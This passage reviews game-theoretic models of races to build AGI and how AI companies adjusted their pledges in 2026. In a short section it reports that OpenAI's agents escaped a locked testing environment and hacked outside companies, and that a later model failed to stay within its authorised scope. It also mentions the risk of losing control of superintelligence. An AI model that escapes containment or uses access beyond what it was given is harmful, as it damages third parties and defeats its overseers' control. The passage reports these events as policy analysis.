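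They do not say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too, so believing that a race is inevitable can help cause one. In 2025 they saw no true race yet, citing low government investment and the movement of staff between leading laboratories and countries. What a country expects its rival to do matters to its decision if the game is a stag hunt, but not if it is a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

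In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this makes racing a worse choice. Rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. If the winner lost control of its system, it would face something stronger than any army. If it kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own government and end the democracy the race was meant to protect. Keeping the project secret would avoid an attack, but they think such a large project would be hard to hide.

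They conclude that the situation is a "trust dilemma", their term for a stag hunt, and illustrate it with R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, a state should pace itself if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. These values assume that each cell of their table lists the second player's payoff first. The usual order would make it a harmony game.

In another of their examples, which requires far more trust, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not go ahead. Both examples can be stag hunts, but a modest gesture might create enough trust in the earlier one, while this one would need very thorough inspection.

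### Sabotage

A country can also try to slow its rival down. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, the chance to strike first, and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce. He finds that each makes the rivalry worse, even repeated play, which can support cooperation in the standard game. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems.

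Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) see sabotage as a source of stability. In the arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project, so none tries. The threat of sabotage does little harm if it works, whereas in Root's equilibrium both countries actually sabotage each other and suffer the damage.

The threat may not be believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could carry it out effectively without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat works only if both sides already believe in it, because a government that expects no attack will keep building, and its rival must then attack or back down. They also expect better algorithms to reduce the need for large data centres, which would leave fewer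 targets.

### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes.

| | One winner? | Who bears the risk? | Same view of the risk? | Does a lead last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Yes, but second place has value | Both, equally | Yes | Depends on the gap between A and B |
| The catastrophe threshold | Yes | Both, equally | Yes | Yes |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes | Both, equally | Yes | Adjustable |
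| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Doubtful | Both | Not modelled | Doubtful |
| Katzke and Futerman | Yes, for the sake of argument | Both | Yes | Yes, unless rivals steal the system or attack |

The value of speed depends on how long a lead lasts. If the loser can copy the winner within months, B is close to A, and even a small shared loss makes racing alone a mistake. Coming second could be better than coming first if the second country avoids the first one's errors. In the RAND model, B would then exceed A, and neither country would want to race.

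Trust matters only if the risk is shared. Suppose, in the RAND example, that each country's racing endangers only itself. A country that races then gains 1.6 and loses c, whatever its rival does. With c = 1 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but with c = 3 it is harmony. A stag hunt can't arise, because a country that would lose more than it gains by racing will slow down even if its rival races. When the risk is shared, slowing down doesn't protect a country from the danger its rival creates by racing.

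### When the players disagree about the risk

Nobody knows the true value of c or q when choosing, so developers act on what they believe. Suppose Ann and Bob run the two programmes in the RAND example. Ann thinks that racing would reduce both their payoffs by 3, and Bob thinks it would reduce them by 1. Given these beliefs, Ann faces a stag hunt and Bob faces a prisoner's dilemma. Bob races whatever Ann does. If Ann knows this, she races too, because she expects to lose the 3 either way.

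Ann expects a payoff of 3 and Bob expects 5, but each would have got 6 if both had held back. They would race whether the real shared cost was 0 or 10. Ann's own estimate of that cost doesn't matter either, because if she is sure that Bob will race, no shared cost is high enough to make her hold back, so one confident developer is enough to make both race.

If Ann doesn't know what Bob believes, she may hold back when she should race. Given her estimate of the cost, she should hold back only if she thinks there is at least a 53% chance that Bob will too. If she holds back and he races, she gets 1.4, less than half of what she would have got by racing.

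The result is different if the second racer adds to the danger. Suppose Ann puts the danger from racing at 3 if one of them races and 6 if both do, while Bob puts it at 1 and 2. Bob still races, but Ann now paces herself because, by her estimate, joining him would add 3 to the danger for an advantage worth 1.6. Her restraint gives Bob a 70% chance of building AGI first, although he is less worried about the danger and may be wrong about it.

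Ann could try to persuade Bob that the cost is above 1.6, which would put them both in a stag hunt. But he has reason to doubt her warnings, just as he would doubt her promises in a stag hunt, because she gains from his restraint even if she plans to race. Evidence he can check himself would be more convincing. Ann also has to know that he is convinced, or she may keep racing because she expects him to. This is why Abraham and colleagues stress common knowledge of the risk, meaning that each country knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

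Which game is being played depends on the beliefs of the people who make the decisions. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments contain rivals with their own aims, and that a party facing an election may favour policies that are bad for the country in the long run. A president who expects the benefits of AGI before the next election and the dangers after it could be in a prisoner's dilemma while the voters are in a stag hunt.

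New evidence can also make cooperation harder. If safety tests convinced Ann that the cost was only 1, her payoffs would become those of a prisoner's dilemma, like Bob's, and she would race even if she were sure that he would not. The race would be less dangerous than she had feared if the tests were right, but if they had missed something, she and Bob would have lost their best reason to slow down.

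## Many developers, hidden progress and the passage of time

More than two companies are trying to build AGI, and each can change its pace from month to month and keep its newest systems secret. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, which allows for any number of teams.

Each team in the model has a random level of skill between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

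Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But one time in n, where n is the number of teams, it would have won anyway, and it now runs an extra risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. The two teams each expect a payoff of 0.25, although each would get 0.5 if both took full precautions. Halving the enmity removes the danger when there are two teams, and lowers it to 60% when there are five.

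The danger also depends on what the teams know. The table uses μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Teams | Nobody's skill is known | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team knows everyone's skill, the strongest team always wins. At e = 1, it chooses a level of safety equal to its lead over the second team, up to the maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions.

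Adding teams does not always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

In this model, every team chooses its level of safety once, and the race then ends. Teams can't adjust their speed as they watch their rivals, or decide to stay out. Armstrong and colleagues noted that a fuller model could let the outcome develop over time. Leaving this out matters most for their finding about information, because a team that learns it has a close rival can only respond by taking fewer precautions.

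### Why quitting alone doesn't help

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, AGI becomes so dangerous that reaching it has a negative expected value, but the firms still race.

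An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Five firms have equal chances of winning, and safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others. The race has a 40% chance of ending in a catastrophe, in which every firm loses 200. Even the winner can expect only 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. Before it knows who will win, each firm expects 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −68, so all five would be better off if nobody raced.

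A firm that quits alone gives up its chance of the prize and still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe. If its departure lowers the risk from 40% to 38%, its expected payoff is −76, which is worse than staying. Quitting would be better only if going from five firms to four brought the risk below 34%. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

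An agreement among all five to stop might or might not hold. A firm that broke it would win for certain, but at a 40% risk its expected payoff would be −20, so it would rather keep to the agreement, as in a stag hunt. However, that risk comes partly from competition, which the agreement removes. With no rivals, a firm could be more careful, and if that cut the risk to 10%, its expected payoff would be 70 and it would be tempted to go ahead.

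In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Extra resources can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, but they make it more dangerous when the number is above it. A firm with 10 units might spend 6 on speed and 4 on safety. With 14 units, it could spend 8 and 6 and be both faster and safer, or 11 and 3 and be faster but less safe. This is probably because a firm has more to gain from protecting AGI when it expects AGI to be worth having. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms.

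The model may also explain why a company would warn of catastrophe, invest billions in AI and ask for regulation all at once. The company may want to slow down, but only if a rule slows its rivals too. Its behaviour doesn't prove this motive, since a large firm might also welcome rules that keep smaller ones out.

### Whether more developers make a race worse

*Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reached a different result. In its model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. As with Olson's claims about group size, the effect of adding competitors depends on what else changes as the group grows.

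Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two cases. If the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, each lab races harder as more compete. If each lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as others join, but in his examples the total risk still rises.

Gan also calculates the effect of a common speed limit. In his main scenario, three labs each put half their computing power into making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under the speed limit that is best for the three labs together, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,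 and Gan does not present them as estimates.

Each lab in this scenario counts only a third of the danger it creates, because a catastrophe would destroy the profits of all three. This alone can't explain why they go so fast. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A lab with no rival to beat would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0075, even if it ignored two thirds of the danger. Competition for the market has to explain the rest. But Gan chose the strength of that competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so his result shows only how strong it would have to be.

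In this scenario, rules about safety spending reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than a speed limit does. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, covers controls and audits but not speed, so Gan expects no slowdown from it. If labs published every finding immediately, they would slow to the common pace, because none could get ahead. Actual releases are delayed and incomplete, and foreign rivals can use them too.

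The models differ on how much one company can achieve by slowing down. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that competitors slow down only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs. In both models, each firm sets its pace in advance, so neither covers the possibility that a firm will speed up again if the others don't follow.

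### Racing ahead of safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wrote soon after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. Its capability is the total progress it has made. The safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady rate g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, or rate of disaster, can grow as that firm moves further above the threshold.

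A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, where β < α. Each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β if both race, and at g(α − β) if both pace themselves along the threshold.

Take α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and g = 0.5, with time in years, and suppose the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 a year. Let the hazard be a constant λ whenever either firm is above the threshold. Two firms that start level on the threshold value permanent pacing at

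1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5

years of current profit, and permanent racing at

1 / (0.3 − 0.2 + λ).

| Hazard per year (λ) | Both pace | Both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.20 | 5 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.40 | 5 | 2 | Pacing |

Racing is worth more than pacing to both firms when

λ < (1 − g)(α − β),

which is 0.1 here. The left side is the danger that racing adds, and the right side is the extra growth in profit. Below this level, a firm can guarantee itself the joint-racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so no threat or promise can keep the two of them pacing forever.

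In the first row, the firms are in a deadlock. A hazard of 0.05 a year means a 39% chance of disaster within ten years, but the firms count only their own lost profits. The conflict is between the firms and everyone else who would suffer from the disaster. An agreement between the firms can't resolve that conflict, but a tax or liability that made them count other people's losses might.

The second cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 0.3 in the example. It applies to a firm that is slightly ahead, on the safety threshold, with a rival that will race whatever happens. By pacing until the rival catches up, the leader avoids the hazard λ but gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. The leader prefers to race when λ is below the cutoff and to pace when λ is above it, so above the cutoff racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

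Between the two cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. In one case from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader slows down, its rival doesn't, and the leader speeds up again, ending up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. So if the firms expect each other to race, slowing down first can fail even when both would gain from pacing.

No range of λ produces a prisoner's dilemma here, because each firm sees the other's progress as it happens. A firm that starts to race gains no lead before its rival responds, so it has no incentive to race alone.

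When the hazard grows with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. The cutoffs keep the same form. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.12, and a hazard of 0.2 moves from the middle region into the region where racing is no longer an equilibrium. Patience also helps sustain pacing when the hazard grows with the gap, because patient firms care more about the greater dangers later in the race.

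Firms that are already above the threshold may not stop. With a hazard of 0.2, two equally advanced firms above it will pause if safety can catch up in less than about 1.6 years. If catching up would take longer, they prefer to keep racing, because a long pause would mean giving up growth while their existing systems remained dangerous. Delaying cooperation can therefore make it impossible, even if nothing else has changed.

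In this model, safety progresses at the same rate whatever the firms do, and it uses none of their resources. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms instead divide their resources between safety and speed. If firms had to spend resources on the safety progress that lets them speed up again, each might leave that work to the other.

### What a secret lead does to an agreement

AI companies usually use new systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a system, after a fixed lag of L years. A firm that secretly starts racing therefore has L years before its rival finds out. By then it leads by L(1 − g), and the rival can never close the gap by racing because both firms have the same top speed.

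As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with late detection, the agreement holds only if the delay is short enough. The table applies their formula to the same example and shows the longest delay at which pacing is still an equilibrium.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 6 months |
| 0.15 | 1.3 years |
| 0.20 | 2.9 years |
| 0.25 | 5.5 years |
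| 0.30 or more | Any |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is only just high enough for the firms to prefer pacing, because even a small head start then makes cheating worthwhile. When the danger is 0.30 or higher, it outweighs even a long head start.

The lags in the table are probably too generous, because in the model hidden systems produce neither profit nor danger until the firm releases them. If a firm can use a hidden system to speed up its own research, its lead could grow much faster than L(1 − g). A hidden system could also cause a disaster before anyone outside the firm knows it exists.

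Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outsiders such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, follow their internal progress. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams take more risks when they know one another's abilities. The findings differ because a firm that discovers a close rival in a race with a single choice can only cut its precautions, while in a race that lasts for years it can keep pacing as long as it sees its rival doing the same. The longer race is closer to how companies work, but Armstrong and colleagues' warning still applies near the end, when a firm may have no later chance to respond.

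### When someone is about to deploy

David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models that final stage and reaches a much darker conclusion. Two players can each deploy AGI at a cost I. With probability π it is safe and brings the first to deploy a prize V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs both players D. In a winner-takes-all race, the two payoffs are

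leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever πV > I, however large D is.

With π = 0.8, I = 8 and D = 100, a player prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 35. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 260 and the lower limit stays at 10. In this model, a worse catastrophe therefore does not deter the players, and they deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of prizes.

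The result depends on comparing leading only with following. If the prize is 20, the leader expects −12 and the follower −20, but both get 0 if neither deploys. If both try to deploy and each has an even chance of being first, each expects −16. These payoffs (R = 0, T = −12, P = −16, S = −20) make a stag hunt, so trust could keep both from deploying. Tan answers that in a race already under way, the rival accelerates by default. That may be true of some races, but the model assumes it without explaining it. A larger D would also make each player more eager for an agreement to wait, as in the RAND model of two countries.

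Competition sped up in 2024 and 2025 despite researchers' warnings, which Tan sees as consistent with the model. But firms that thought the danger was small would have behaved the same way, and so would firms in the deadlock that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

Players who think they are safer than their rivals have another reason to deploy. Suppose Ann believes her AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and Bob's has a 70% chance. By her estimate, deploying first reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 10. This is more than the 8 she loses by deploying, so she would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. If Bob also believes his AGI is the safer one, both will rush to deploy first because each thinks the other's AGI is more dangerous.

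Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to be first. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives at least 42% of the prize. Tan's other remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. Liability would have to deter unsafe deployment beforehand, since nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe.

### Two-player races in the laboratory

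In these models, payoffs determine what players should do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how 338 people played an idealised AI race in pairs. In every round, each participant chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

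Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it. The winner, or each of two tied players, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who finished behind got no prize but faced no risk of a setback.

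In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a player who chose Safe in a round got 1 if the other player did too and 0.6 if not. A player who chose Unsafe got 2.4 against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. The race lasted nine rounds on average, so two players who always chose Safe could each expect 9 + 50 = 59. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect 18 + 50 = 68, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback.

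The table treats the race as a single choice between always playing Safe (cooperating) and always playing Unsafe (defecting).

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

At 10%, both players do better if both always play Unsafe, so this condition is not a social dilemma and choosing Unsafe is not a failure to cooperate. At the higher levels, both would gain from mutual restraint. Private risk can produce a stag hunt here, unlike in the RAND example, because a player who suffers a setback loses everything rather than a fixed amount.

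Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 60% as with 90%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

The table suggests a large difference between those two conditions, since a player should always play Safe at 60% only if the other is at least 68% likely to do so, while at 90% a likelihood of 3% is enough. But participants could also mix their choices. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize for a small risk. Its expected payoff is about 103 at 60% and 99 at 90%, compared with 59 for staying Safe. The temptation to cheat once was therefore almost the same in both conditions, which may help explain why behaviour was similar.

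The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. In the clearest one, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the other player had just done so. Participants who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later. The response to rivals resembles conditional cooperation in public goods experiments, but the researchers found it only after their predictions had failed, so it needs a new test.

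The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both participants had played Safe, each step of lead cut a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, each step of lead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often overall, but the experiment did not randomly assign who fell behind, so it can't establish that falling behind was the cause.

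Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Always playing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the leading strategy started with Unsafe and then copied the other player, and at 90% it started with Safe and then copied. The simulation that best matched the participants included so much random behaviour that payoffs had little influence on which strategies spread, so the match does little to explain why people chose as they did.

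The experiment did not test the central question about AI races, because one player's recklessness never caused a setback for the other. People might be more careful if their choices could ruin everyone, or they might reason as Tan's players do and race because their own restraint can't protect them. The results also offer no direct evidence about larger numbers of players, secret progress or quitting, because the experiment had only two players, who could see each other's last move and couldn't leave the race. A company's board may also choose differently from an individual in a short game.

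Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to races with three to five players. Models that chose Unsafe equally often overall could respond quite differently to risk, their rivals' moves and their own position. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs. Relabelling the choices without changing the game could also change what a model did. Simulated races between language models are therefore a poor substitute for experiments with people, and even weaker evidence about companies.

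## Safety work, shared accidents and conditional promises

The costly decisions AI companies made about speed and safety in 2026 are better evidence of their incentives than a laboratory game. But the decisions are hard to interpret because companies use "safety" for several kinds of work and have different reasons to neglect each.

| Kind of safety work | Who benefits | How efforts combine | Likely shortfall |
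|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Every developer | Often best shot | Too little research, or delay while each waits for another |
| Avoiding a catastrophe | Everyone | Weakest link, if the risks are high | Too little care, especially by the least careful developer |
| Safeguards for a firm's own customers | Mostly the firm and its customers | Separately for each firm | Small, if customers can judge the product |
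| Public trust in the industry | Every developer | One accident can reduce it for all | Too little care to protect it |

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that companies invest too little in inventions because others can copy them, and *Position* (2025) applies this argument to AI. It proposes that the largest developers should have to release small "analog" versions of their models, so that outside researchers can work out safety methods for the full-sized ones. Suppose a method costs 20 to develop and is worth 10 to each of five developers. None will pay for it alone, although it is worth 50 to them together. A developer that expected half of that gain, or 25, would pay, as in one of Olson's privileged groups. But even after a method is published, each developer may leave it out if it slows a product down.

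*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes avoiding a catastrophe as a classic free-rider problem, because one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry and most of the losses would fall on its competitors. Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much it costs to be careful. Suppose each of two developers has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, which would mean a loss of 100 for each of them, and a precaution would remove a developer's own chance of causing one. The precaution is worth 10 to a developer if the other is careful, but only 9 if the other is careless, because one time in ten the other would have caused the disaster anyway.

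| Cost of the precaution | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 9 | Harmony |
| 9 to 10 | Stag hunt |
| 10 to 19 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 19 | Deadlock |

The stag hunt covers a narrow range of costs because a small risk from one developer barely reduces the value of the other's care. If each had a 50% chance of causing the disaster, the stag hunt would cover costs from 25 to 50 and the prisoner's dilemma costs from 50 to 75. Catastrophe is therefore closest to a weakest-link problem when the risks are high. The table counts only the developers' own losses, so the public might want a precaution that costs more than 19 even though neither developer would.

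Safeguards that protect a firm's customers are closer to a private good than a public one. A company that sells an AI assistant has good reason to stop it from deleting a customer's files, because the customer can switch to a competitor's assistant. The incentive is weaker when customers can't judge how safe a product is, or when the harm falls on somebody else.

Public trust resembles a commons only to the extent that the public blames the whole industry for one firm's accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares a serious AI accident to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and warns of a new "AI winter", a period when interest and investment collapse. If an accident costs the industry 100 in lost sales, spread in proportion to market share, a careless firm with a fifth of the market loses 20 and its rivals lose 80. If its customers switch to rivals instead, the careless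 firm bears most of the cost and has a stronger reason to be careful.

The same paper points out that good intentions would not remove the danger. If five well-meaning developers each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Fines and rewards do little to prevent honest mistakes, but sharing test results might help.

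There is some evidence that companies supply too little of this work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, gave seven developers in summer 2025 for their preparations against existential risks. None got higher than a D. Free-riding would produce low grades, but a company would also get them if it thought the risk was tiny or didn't know how to reduce it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of papers on AI safety and AI ethics, found that the papers discussing race incentives largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

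### What a slowdown can reveal

A company that slows down substantially when its rivals don't is probably in a harmony game, at least for that decision, because restraint benefits it whatever its rivals do. If it races when its rivals race, it could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Telling which requires seeing what it does once it is sure that its rivals have slowed, and that evidence is much harder to get.

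### Anthropic's conditional pledge

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company replaced that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

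This is an argument that cooperating alone is worse than everyone defecting (P > S), which is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. The new commitments are better evidence of which game Anthropic thinks it is in. It promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will match their precautions and delay its own work if necessary. It also promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. The first promise fits how a player in a stag hunt would behave. The second resembles the behavior of the front-runner in the model by Roussel and colleagues, which can pause because it will probably win anyway.

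The first promise is weak evidence, though. It applies only if all the relevant competitors qualify, and Anthropic decides whether they do. Until then, the company gives up nothing. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain from promising this, whether or not it kept the promise.

The policy also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against people using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, the company lists measures of its own but says it cannot guarantee the level of safety by itself. This roughly matches the cost table, in which a company takes cheap precautions alone and expensive ones only if others do. It could also reflect uncertainty about how to make such advanced systems safe.

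People close to the company disagree about how binding the old pledge was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writes that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong replied that employees had more than a dozen times described the policy as binding. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Rivals who saw the company drop one pledge have reason to question whether it would keep another.

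By June, Anthropic was saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) contrasts this with the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. No laboratory paused then, and Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

In July, employees of the leading developers published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers included chief executives and chief scientists. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and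 Anthropic both endorsed it.

Press coverage called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. The letter's request would be odd in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because proof that a rival is holding back gives no company a reason to do the same. The request makes more sense in a stag hunt or a repeated game, and the signers may have had either in mind. Signing also required little, and employees don't set their companies' schedules.

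### Pauses after the July breach

A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that OpenAI slowed its wider development and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra. Anthropic, which had also had incidents, announced in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope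 in internal tests.

None of these decisions depended on a promise from a rival, so they fit the case in which restraint benefits a firm even if its rivals do not join in. OpenAI had private reasons to stop. Another breach could have brought lawsuits and investigations, and few businesses will buy an agent that attacks computers it was told to leave alone. These reasons would be much weaker for a danger that fell mainly on outsiders or had not yet caused an embarrassing incident. A company can also stop for a few weeks to fix a fault and still be in a prisoner's dilemma over how fast to develop AI in the long run.

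### One promise matched

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress and proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

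Altman replied that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-level access, and Elon Musk, who leads the rival developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. One company committed first and another followed, as in a stag hunt with a visible leader. But a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down, and the reassurance to customers and investors may outweigh what it gives up. Neither Altman nor Musk committed to a slower pace.

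Evaluators could still matter a great deal, because outsiders have few other ways to check a pacing agreement. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, compares the problem to the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes. An evaluator working inside the company could tell the difference, but outsiders could rely on the evaluator's report only if the company didn't control it. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, notes that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

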